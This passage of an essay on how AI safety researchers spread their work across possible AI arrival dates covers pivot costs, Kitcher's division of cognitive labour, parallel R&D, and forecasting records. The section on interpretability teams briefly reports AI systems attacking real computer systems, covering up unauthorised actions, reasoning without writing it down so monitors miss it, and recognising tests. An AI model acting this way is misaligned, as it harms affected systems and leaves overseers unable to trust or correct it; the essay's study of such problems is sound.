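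Companies can move people more easily, by reassigning them. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety work before it announced its larger transfer in November 2026. Most of the first group came from teams that train and run its models, so they probably have much of the technical knowledge that the new work needs. Unlike NIH, Anthropic also doesn't have to offer each employee enough money to overcome their attachment to an old topic.

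### A young field with AI assistants

Neither study covers AI safety, where researchers can switch to a different scenario without changing subject. Someone who studies how governments could inspect data centres might move from a 2028 scenario to a 2040 one and still cite the same journals. Hill and colleagues would score that as almost no pivot. An interpretability researcher who took up treaty law would score close to 1, even if both projects assumed the same date. Researchers should therefore judge how hard a move would be by the skills and contacts they would have to replace, not by the number of years between the two scenarios.

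AI safety is also young. Few people have decades of specialised knowledge to lose, most don't need a laboratory, and a newcomer to a neglected topic has few established experts to catch up with. This should make the penalty for changing direction smaller than in medicine. But Hill and colleagues found the penalty among early-career scientists too, so having little specialised knowledge to lose doesn't remove it on its own.

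Capable AI assistants could make it even easier to change direction by explaining an unfamiliar literature, writing code and catching beginners' mistakes. So far, though, scientists who use AI don't seem to be exploring more. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study in *Nature* in which James Evans and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41 million papers were produced with the help of AI. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

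Productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so the threefold difference could be partly a selection effect. The study also appeared in January 2026, so it is weak evidence about the AI agents of late 2026. But it does suggest a reason why people might not change topics more often even if AI makes switching easier. If AI makes someone three times as productive on both her old topic and a new one, she has no more reason to move than before. AI has to help more with the new topic to change her choice. It is also unlikely to earn her the trust of officials who have never met her.

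### Does work for early AI carry over better?

A researcher doesn't need to change direction if her existing work is still useful in the scenario that occurs. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early AI to transfer fairly well if AI comes late, but work aimed at late AI to transfer less well if AI comes early.

How much this matters depends on the difference between the two. Let *e* be the share of its value that early-AI work keeps if AI comes late, and *l* the share that late-AI work keeps if AI comes early. If the two kinds of work are otherwise equally valuable, early-AI work is the better choice when

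**probability of early AI ÷ probability of late AI > (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *l*)**

If early-AI work keeps 50% of its value when AI arrives late, and late-AI work keeps 20% when AI arrives early, early-AI work is better as long as early AI is more than about 38% likely. If early-AI work keeps 80% instead, the threshold falls to 20%. But if both keep 80%, the threshold is 50%, the same as if neither kept any value.

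Different kinds of work carry over to different degrees:

| What happens if the date changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mostly carries over | Methods for supervising AI systems, interpretability, domestic regulation, safety practices inside AI companies |
| Needs an early start | Outreach to students, international agreements, careers in elected office, gaining citizenship of an influential country |
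| Lapses if AI is built differently | Safety measures for one training method, detailed plans based on today's techniques, chip controls if powerful AI no longer needs many chips |

The examples in the second row are the best support for Greenblatt's claim. If AI comes in 2029, a treaty due to take effect in 2038 will still be a draft. Slow projects often produce most of their value at the end, so a half-finished project is worth much less than half of a finished one. This doesn't apply to all work aimed at scenarios where AI comes late. A theoretical result about how to make any AI system safe could be useful as soon as somebody proves it.

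The third row is the main exception in the other direction, and the problem can affect regulation as well as technical methods. A law that requires companies to test for dangerous abilities will probably stay useful longer than one that applies only to models trained with a certain amount of computing power. If a new kind of AI reduced *e* to 20%, while late-AI work kept 50% of its value, early AI would have to be more than about 62% likely for early-AI work to be the better choice.

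Forethought points out that work on early AI also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI comes late. Their findings might be obsolete by then, but they would still know how to do research and whom to ask for help. This argument depends on a low pivot penalty. If researchers lose most of their productivity when they change topic, a community trained on the wrong problem is much less useful.

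### Starting early and turning later

The order in which researchers prepare for different dates matters because they can't go back to prepare for a date that has passed. A group can prepare for early AI first, then turn to late AI if AI hasn't arrived by the early date. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to choose later, after learning more.

That doesn't necessarily make it right to start with early AI. Suppose AI will arrive in either 5 years or 15, with equal probability, and a group produces one unit of useful work a year for the date it is preparing for, none of which helps with the other date. If it spends 5 years on the early date and then switches to the late one, its expected output is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5. If it prepares for the late date from the start, its expected output is also 7.5 (0.5 × 15). But if the group loses two years of work by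 switching, starting with early AI yields only 6.5, so it would do better to prepare for the late date from the start.

Diminishing returns change the answer. Suppose nobody else works on either topic and the group's output grows with the square root of the years it spends on each. It then gets 2.7 units by starting with early AI and switching to late AI, compared with 1.9 by preparing only for late AI. Losing two years to the switch would lower the 2.7 to 2.5, still well above 1.9. The last five years of a fifteen-year effort on late AI add relatively little, so the group gives up less by spending its first five years on early AI.

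But the calculation assumes that ten years of work on late AI are useful whenever they begin. If the group plans to prepare for late AI by building an institution that takes 12 years to build, it has to start by year 3. It won't find out that AI hasn't arrived early until year 5, which is too late. The deadline may be even sooner, because governments and companies could make the decisions that matter well before AI arrives. If they make them two years before, the group has to start by year 1. Forethought similarly warns that postponing all work for late AI has drawbacks.

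A group can sometimes start a slow project without giving up much of its work on early AI. If one person out of ten starts the project while the other nine prepare for early AI, the early work loses about 5% of its output, assuming output grows with the square root of the number of people. That is a small loss if one person is enough to keep the project on schedule, as may be true in the first years of founding a field or negotiating access to data. If the project needed all ten from the beginning, that person's effort would be wasted.

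### Two interpretability teams change course

On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved over the past year towards research that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, or by about June 2028. Before that, the team had mainly pursued the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts produce a model's behaviour. It also continues some basic science on how models think and generalise.

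One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning goes unwritten, safety teams need tools that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

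The other pressure comes from incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out. Anthropic's team has put a lot of work into these investigations.

Progress on the original goal also influenced the decision. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence.

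Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now tries to solve problems that stand directly in the way of advanced AI going well, chooses them by comparative advantage, and measures its progress with experiments.

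In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which matters because a model might behave well only during tests. Researchers can study it in existing models and find out quickly whether a method works.

Both teams changed course after setbacks in the field. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the excitement in 2023, when researchers found that combinations of neurons seemed to represent recognisable concepts. By 2024–2025, methods that had worked on very simple models were failing on real ones, different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and using the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked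 no better than simpler methods.

So neither team changed direction purely because it expected AI to arrive early. Even someone who expected AI in 2045 might have left a research programme that was going badly. DeepMind's team wanted a better way to choose problems and test its results, while Anthropic's was also responding to incidents and to models that reveal less of their reasoning. Neither move required many new skills. The researchers still study the insides of neural networks, and much of what they knew still applies. They changed how soon they expect their work to be useful much more than they changed their subject, so we can learn little from these cases about how hard it would be for them to take up, say, treaty design.

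Changing direction could have a different serious drawback if full understanding of neural networks turns out to be achievable. On 15 October 2026, seven weeks before Lindsey's update, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it may be much more achievable than he had feared. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so that nobody could read a network without first training a second model to untangle it. Cammarata thinks poor tools and fixable design flaws misled them. From a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron directions have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

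Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that this will lead to a complete picture. A neuron that detects pointed objects might look harmless alone but help represent a dangerous plan when it fires together with another.

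The two teams gave up little if Nanda is right, but if Cammarata is right, they left the older goal just as better tools were making it easier, and a field that expects late AI has a strong reason to keep some people on it. The teams could probably return easily, since they still work on the same kind of models. In his essay, Cammarata returns to studying individual neurons and circuits, as he did with Chris Olah in 2019, before much of the field gave up on that approach.

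## Whether researchers who choose separately cover the important futures

Two leading interpretability teams turned away from the same long-term goal within about a year of each other, each for its own reasons. Both decisions could be sensible and still leave too few people pursuing that goal. Researchers choosing which futures to study run the same risk. If each picks the future that looks best to her, every important future may get someone, or nearly everyone may end up studying the same one. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for decades, and some think that ambitious scientists spread out across projects better than high-minded ones.

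### Why sensible researchers crowd together

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. Only model-building would have worked, so they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist judged the odds correctly and chose the better method, but the group needed someone to consider where one more person would help most.

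In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

***p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))**

Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people bring it close to that ceiling. If *N* people are available, the best number to put on the first method is

***n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k***

Suppose there are 100 chemists, the ceilings are 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, and *k* is 0.1. The best split is about 53 chemists on X-rays and 47 on models, which gives the group an 89% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone uses X-rays. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods will work, so the two chances add up. The split is nearly even because a few dozen people are enough to bring either method close to its ceiling.

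A researcher can therefore believe that the popular approach is more promising and still be right to work on the other one. Kitcher's example is Alexander du Toit, one of a few geologists who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible. Du Toit turned out to be right, but Kitcher doesn't judge such people only by results. He also thinks it wasn't bad that Joseph Priestley kept defending the mistaken phlogiston theory of burning after nearly every other chemist had given it up.

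### Credit for being first

Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist's chance of winning is then her group's chance of success divided by the size of the group. Crowding makes the X-ray group less attractive, so some of its members leave. With the same numbers, the chemists settle into a split of about 68 to 32 without anyone planning it, and their combined chance of success is 88.7%, less than a percentage point below the best possible.

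Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that real science has a reward of this kind. The priority rule gives almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He thinks the rule is especially good at distributing scientists across projects when a second success would add little to the first.

AI safety doesn't fit that condition well, because a second way to prevent an AI takeover is valuable when the first might fail. The timing of credit is a bigger problem. Someone who prepares for AI in 2045 can't show that her work succeeded until then, and in the meantime she depends on employers, grantmakers and readers who judge her topic by what they currently expect. If most of them expect AI in 2028, ambition will lead her to study that scenario instead.

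Even when scientists can see a success, they may credit the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that prestige builds up as individual scientists hear about a discovery and associate it with a name, without a central body to assign it. This favours well-connected people. Thomas Schelling is famous for a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, though James Sakoda had published a more general one first. Rubin and Schneider argue that the priority rule can in this way push the distribution of scientists away from the best one. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) adds that Strevens's defence of the rule relies on strong assumptions about whether other scientists can replicate the findings that earn the credit. Methods for controlling future AI systems can't yet be replicated, because those systems don't exist.

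Ambition also fails to spread researchers across methods when a few people can achieve very little. Suppose each method needs 30 chemists to reach its maximum chance of success, and progress is slow until a group has formed. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who left to build models alone would have a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody leaves. In this version of Kitcher's model, at least eight people would have to move together for each of them to have a better chance of the prize. Kitcher's solution relies on the head of a laboratory, who can move a whole team at once.

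### Seeing what other people are doing

Prize-seekers distribute themselves well only if they know how many people are already working on each project. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested how much this matters by simulating 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project. The projects had the same payoff and, with enough staff, the same chance of success. Each scientist was rewarded in proportion to how much she added to her project's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg scattered the scientists over a map 35 units across and let each see only the colleagues within a certain distance.

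When the scientists could see everyone, they divided themselves well between the two projects. When they could see no further than 12 units, most of them chose the easier project, a severe misallocation for a group of that size. When they could see less than 7 units, a range that covers only about an eighth of the map, none of the 500 chose the harder project. The scientists counted only the people they could see, so they underestimated how many others were working on the easier project.

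Real researchers would take some account of colleagues they can't see. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that this would solve the problem, because scientists mostly talk to people who work on similar things and rarely know how big their field is. An engineer preparing for early AI and a treaty specialist preparing for late AI might each conclude that her own topic was the more crowded of the two.

Disagreement about how hard the projects were also led some scientists to the wrong project, even though their estimates were right on average. As estimates varied more, the share of misplaced scientists rose from 1% to 7%, and it reached nearly 12% when the two projects differed more in difficulty. In a group of 50, about 17% were misplaced in the opposite direction, towards the harder project. So in a small field, too many people can end up on the topic that looks neglected.

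Shared mistakes are probably a greater danger in AI safety than scattered ones. If the forecasts most researchers rely on predict events two years too early, their estimates will all be wrong in the same direction.

### Agreeing too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that more communication among researchers can do harm, even though it should help if they know too little about one another's choices. In his model, doctors choose between a familiar drug and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she currently thinks is better, then updates her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. A chance run of bad results can convince everyone to give up on the new drug even if it is better. Nobody then collects more data on it, so nobody discovers the mistake. Groups that shared fewer results took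 longer to agree but were more often right.

Similarly, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after a 1954 study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria. The study had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

Zollman's result depends heavily on the settings of his simulations, in which the familiar drug worked 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many other combinations of settings, with up to 100 researchers. Sharing less helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise it only slowed them down.

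That is a poor basis for telling AI safety researchers to read less of one another's work. Their questions may well be as hard as the one in Zollman's model, but his doctors get new results in every round. Researchers who prepare for AI in 2040 get hardly any direct evidence before then about whether their preparations will work, so they could all abandon that future without having seen any disappointing results.

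### Parallel research on purpose

Governments sometimes plan the spread of projects deliberately. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson analysed how many prototypes of a fighter aircraft an air force should pay for at once. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes Nelson's example. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 60% chance of being a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. After testing the prototypes, the air force finishes only one design, choosing a good one if any are good.

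| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay adds $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the air force is less likely to get stuck with a poor design. If delay is as costly as in the last column, three are best. Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out: building one prototype at a time and starting another only if the last was poor. With a limit of three, this costs only $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months, which brings the total to about $146 million including the cost of delay. So building one at a time is better only for people who can wait. Researchers could perhaps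 try three safety methods one after another if they are preparing for AI in 2045, but not if they are preparing for it in 2028.

The United States did something similar while developing the atomic bomb. According to Scherer, officials initially backed five methods of producing fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a programme that backed only the current favourite would have kept switching.

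Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, is a more recent case. It supported six candidates with research money, manufacturing capacity or advance orders, and a seventh from Merck also received funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials*. The government's audit office, GAO, found that officials had picked candidates that stimulate the immune system in different ways, and that companies had started large-scale manufacturing during trials. GAO also reported that by 30 January 2021, about eight months after the programme began, five of the six were in the last phase of trials and regulators had authorised two for emergency use. The programme spent more than $30 billion, some of it on vaccines that American regulators had not authorised, according to a Reuters report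 in Rappler.

The variety of vaccine candidates mattered as well as the number. Suppose each type of vaccine has a 70% chance of working at all, and each candidate of a working type has a 60% chance of success. The chance that at least one of two candidates succeeds is 59% if they are the same type and 66% if they are different types. Similarly, two AI safety teams are a better hedge if they don't both rely on future AI writing out its reasoning in plain language.

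### When nobody can tell what worked

Warp Speed could tolerate failures because trials showed which vaccines worked before the public received them. The benefit of a second prototype in Nelson's example also depends on testing. If the tests revealed nothing, the air force would have to choose between the two prototypes at random, and the second would add $10 million to the cost without saving any time.

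Tests that are merely unreliable fall in between. If one prototype is good and the other poor, and testing leads the air force to the good one with probability *a*, the expected cost of building two is 112 − 24*a* million dollars. This is less than the $90 million cost of building one if *a* is above about 92%. If each month of delay adds $1 million, 76% is enough.

AI safety researchers often have no test that good. Anthropic warned in 2023 that, until very powerful systems exist, a situation where alignment has failed might look like one where it was easy. If a company can't tell which of two safety methods works, funding both helps mainly if it can use them together. For example, it can use one method to train an aligned model and another to monitor that model, but it usually can't combine two rival designs for the model itself.

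If one researcher writes a plan for AI arriving in 2028 and another writes one for 2040, the date AI arrives determines which plan is needed. Testing the plans' quality can't show that either is unnecessary. The lack of good tests therefore weakens the case for trying many approaches to one future much more than the case for preparing for several. But the field also can't save money by dropping the future that won't happen early on, as the air force drops a poor prototype, because it learns only gradually which future is coming.

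### Agreement as evidence

Researchers may crowd into a topic because it is the best one, not because they failed to coordinate. John Wentworth has described how he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, three alignment researchers who started from very different places, all came to work on roughly the same problem of what abstractions are and where human concepts come from. He thinks researchers tend to converge as they spend longer in the field and learn what is holding up progress. If he is right, asking some of them to switch topics for the sake of variety would waste their experience.

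Such agreement is stronger evidence if the researchers reached it independently. Suppose there are ten possible topics, and each researcher has a 40% chance of picking the best one and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If three researchers choose independently and all pick the same topic, the probability that it is the best one is 96%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is only 40%.

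Most agreement in AI safety lies between these extremes, since researchers meet at the same conferences and apply to the same funders. To judge a particular case, it helps to know what each person believed before hearing from the others, and whether they would have lost a job by reaching a different conclusion. For example, agreement about early AI is weak evidence when it comes from people whom AI companies hired to work on early AI.

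The 96% is the probability that the topic is best for the next person on average, without accounting for how many people already work on it, so even a figure that high doesn't mean that everyone should join. Kitcher's chemists should have split up even though they all agreed.

### Whether efforts add up

Nate Soares of MIRI worries instead that alignment researchers are too scattered to help one another. In his view their efforts don't "stack", because talented newcomers tend to start new lines of research instead of speeding up existing ones. In what he calls a crappy toy model, every line of research takes 30 years to succeed, so starting ten more wouldn't produce a solution any sooner.

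Several readers replied that the model's conclusion depends entirely on the fixed 30 years. If some ideas might succeed much sooner, trying more of them helps a lot. With 20 independent lines of research, each with a 5% chance of success within ten years, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. One reader had simulated cases where a few attempts do vastly better than the rest, and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. That reader accepted part of Soares's point, since even the luckiest idea may need some minimum number of years.

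Others thought a young field should explore widely, then focus on whatever looks most promising. Another disagreed with both sides, arguing that no single idea will "solve" alignment, but any rigorous one would make AI somewhat safer if companies used it. On this view, researchers should strengthen existing ideas and persuade companies to adopt them, especially if time is short.

The dispute affects how to count the people preparing for a future. In the example with square-root returns, 95 researchers were already working on early AI, so one more added little. But if those 95 are following 40 unrelated ideas, most of the ideas have only two or three people, and a newcomer who joined one might help a lot. Before leaving a crowded future for a less popular one, a researcher should therefore look at the particular project she would otherwise join.

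### The missing count

Nobody can say how far the field is from a good spread of work across AI arrival dates without knowing the current spread. This is why Ord, in his essay for Forethought, only suspects that specialists are betting too heavily on early AI. He wants funders, career advisers and field-builders to consider the whole portfolio because the arrival date is so uncertain, but that is hard without a count of who is working on what. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each range of dates. One of his readers proposed a table with kinds of work as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough rating of influence in each cell. Comparing this table with where people actually work would reveal the gaps.

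Published figures usually don't show which dates people are preparing for. The estimate that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate groups people by the work they do, and Anthropic's announcement that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work gives their departments. Many of these people may never have decided which dates to prepare for.

Counting them would also require agreement on how to count work that is useful in more than one scenario. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 50 do work that is useful only if AI comes early, 20 do work that is useful only if it comes late, and 30 do work that is useful either way. Then 50 researchers are doing something useful for late AI. Someone who files the 30 under early AI, because they use today's models, will instead report a split of 80 to 20 and call late AI badly neglected. Anyone surveying the field would need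 to ask researchers how useful their projects would still be if AI came ten years later than they expect.

A useful count would also have to include unpublished work inside AI companies and an estimate of who will join later. It could be rough, because in the square-root example a moderately wrong split reduced the field's expected output by only a percent or two. A survey accurate enough to distinguish a 95 to 5 split from a 70 to 30 split would catch most of the mistakes that matter.

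### What funders can do

Funders can produce part of this count because they read applications long before anyone else reads the results. A large funder could ask every applicant which arrival dates the project assumes, then publish the totals. This would add only one question to the form, and it would give each researcher a wider view of what others are working on, which Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations suggest matters most.

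They can also hire a whole group at once, so that nobody has to be the first to study an AI scenario set in 2045, and pay its members for good work whether or not that scenario happens. The researchers then don't bear all the risk of work done for everyone's benefit.

Funders can also commit money in stages. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier version of his analysis, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense early in a programme, when uncertainty is large and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. A funder could pay several small teams for six months each to work out what preparing for late AI would involve, and expand only the best. If it can see which attempts have failed, it can start with a few and run more as time runs out. In one of Scherer's examples, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the aim is a 95% chance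 overall. The cheapest plan allows for 6 attempts in the first period and 17 in the sixth, and stops as soon as one succeeds.

But a funder that dominates a field can impose its forecast on everyone who needs a grant. Several funders acting separately can repeat the researchers' problem on a larger scale. If five of them notice the same gap and each pays for a team of eight, a topic that needed ten people gets forty. Because there are far fewer funders than researchers, they can avoid this fairly easily by telling one another what they plan to fund. Funders have much less say over staff at AI companies, whose managers decide what they work on.

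## How far probability and influence can be estimated

A funder who wants to fill gaps needs estimates of probability and influence to tell a neglected future from one that deserves little work. Concentrating effort helps only if those estimates rank futures better than chance. Suppose the errors in a researcher's estimates are about as large as the real differences between futures, and both follow bell curves. When she compares two futures, the one that looks better will be better about 75% of the time. If the errors are three times as large as the differences, the figure is 60%. Being right 60% of the time is enough to settle a choice that requires no sacrifice, but it is a poor reason to give up ten years of expertise or to move most of a field.

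### The record on dates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity that rewarded specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) for persuading one another. Convergence Analysis reports that after months of debate the two groups' estimates of AI risk had not converged. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

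In 2025 the institute checked some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists, but a few maths and benchmark questions can't show who is right about extinction. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts who make regular forecasts, which it can grade as they come due.

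Surveys of AI researchers have a different weakness, which is that the answers depend on how the question is framed. In the 2023 survey, the median forecasts for two milestones that sound nearly the same, machines outperforming humans at every task and the full automation of labour, were 69 years apart. Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, warned that because of such framing effects even the average answer isn't an accurate guide. Forecasts also change quickly. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that researchers' timelines became about 30% shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, whereas it would have fallen only to about 45 if the first forecast had been right.

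Metaculus has done worse on AI than on other subjects. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, its forecasts only narrowly beat chance. In another analysis, its forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.207. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Individual forecasters have mixed records too. The team behind the annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This 48% hit rate is hard to judge without the odds the team would have given, because it would be excellent for bold predictions but poor for safe ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. Three were on track, and four were open or too early to grade. The prediction that openly available models would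 fade was clearly wrong, which matters to anyone choosing a scenario based on who leads in AI.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised that estimate to 70–90%. By November, the group calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The November figure measures something different from the earlier ones, so it doesn't mean that everything in the scenario is ahead of schedule.

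The group's forecasts changed direction during the same year. In January, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The August forecasts for the same milestone were:

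| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They set the model in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and company revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three gave similar dates. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Similar results from different methods offer little protection against error if the methods share a wrong assumption.

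Lifland's median for an AI that could replace human AI researchers then moved from about 2030 to 2027. Someone who chose her research topic by his median would have had a very different plan in August than in November. Researchers can lose a lot by changing direction, so she couldn't reasonably follow every revision.

### What the evidence of late 2026 adds

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. The figure could also understate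 future progress if automating more research speeds up development further.

"Twice as fast" also assumes that every point on the index stands for the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units like those of a thermometer. If later points are easier to gain than earlier ones, an index can show acceleration even when ability is growing steadily.

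Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results for public models. The length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year. The best models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

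Extrapolating that trend to a date also requires an estimate of the task length at which AI can do the whole job. If it is a working month of about 170 hours, models reach it in under ten months, and if it is a working year of 2,000 hours, they reach it in about 22 months. Lifland and colleagues say it isn't clear that any finite length would be enough. Measurement error also makes the date uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model for which METR's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at the current rate.

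The gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on real research than such charts suggest. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives agents' estimated success on the company's own research tasks:

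| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure, agents complete half of tasks that take a person about three hours, whereas METR's figure is 27 hours. So Naam is right that a benchmark can overstate what AI does in a real laboratory. But in the same table, agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has published less, while METR's report on acceleration covers only Anthropic, so their results may differ simply because the companies do.

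In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the forecasts should move but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of having an AI in 2027 that can take over AI research at somewhat under 50%. Unless someone slows development, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks any plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for a later date.

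He and the AI Futures Project disagree about 2027, but both think it more likely than not that such an AI, or something close to it, will exist by the end of 2028 if development continues at full speed. A researcher who only needs to know whether early AI is more than about 38% likely, as in the earlier example about work that carries over, can use their forecasts despite the disagreement. But she can't treat the forecasts as independent, because both draw on METR's work inside Anthropic, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access.

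### Why influence is harder

Forecasters can't check an estimate of influence against what happened, the way they can check a predicted date, because nobody observes what would have happened without the work. If AI arrives in 2028 and goes well, researchers will still disagree about whether ten more people working on treaties would have helped.

*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, by Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, is one of the few attempts to quantify influence. It extends Karnofsky's nearcast about the company Magma. Lifland and Siegmann wanted to estimate the benefit of doubling the effort on AI risk, but found it easier to imagine losing half of the people working on it, weighted by talent. They expressed the damage as a share of the existing chance of success. For example, if the risk rose from 20% to 25%, the chance of success would fall from 80% to 75%,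 a relative loss of 6.25%.

| | Chance that Magma avoids catastrophe | Share of that chance lost with half the people |
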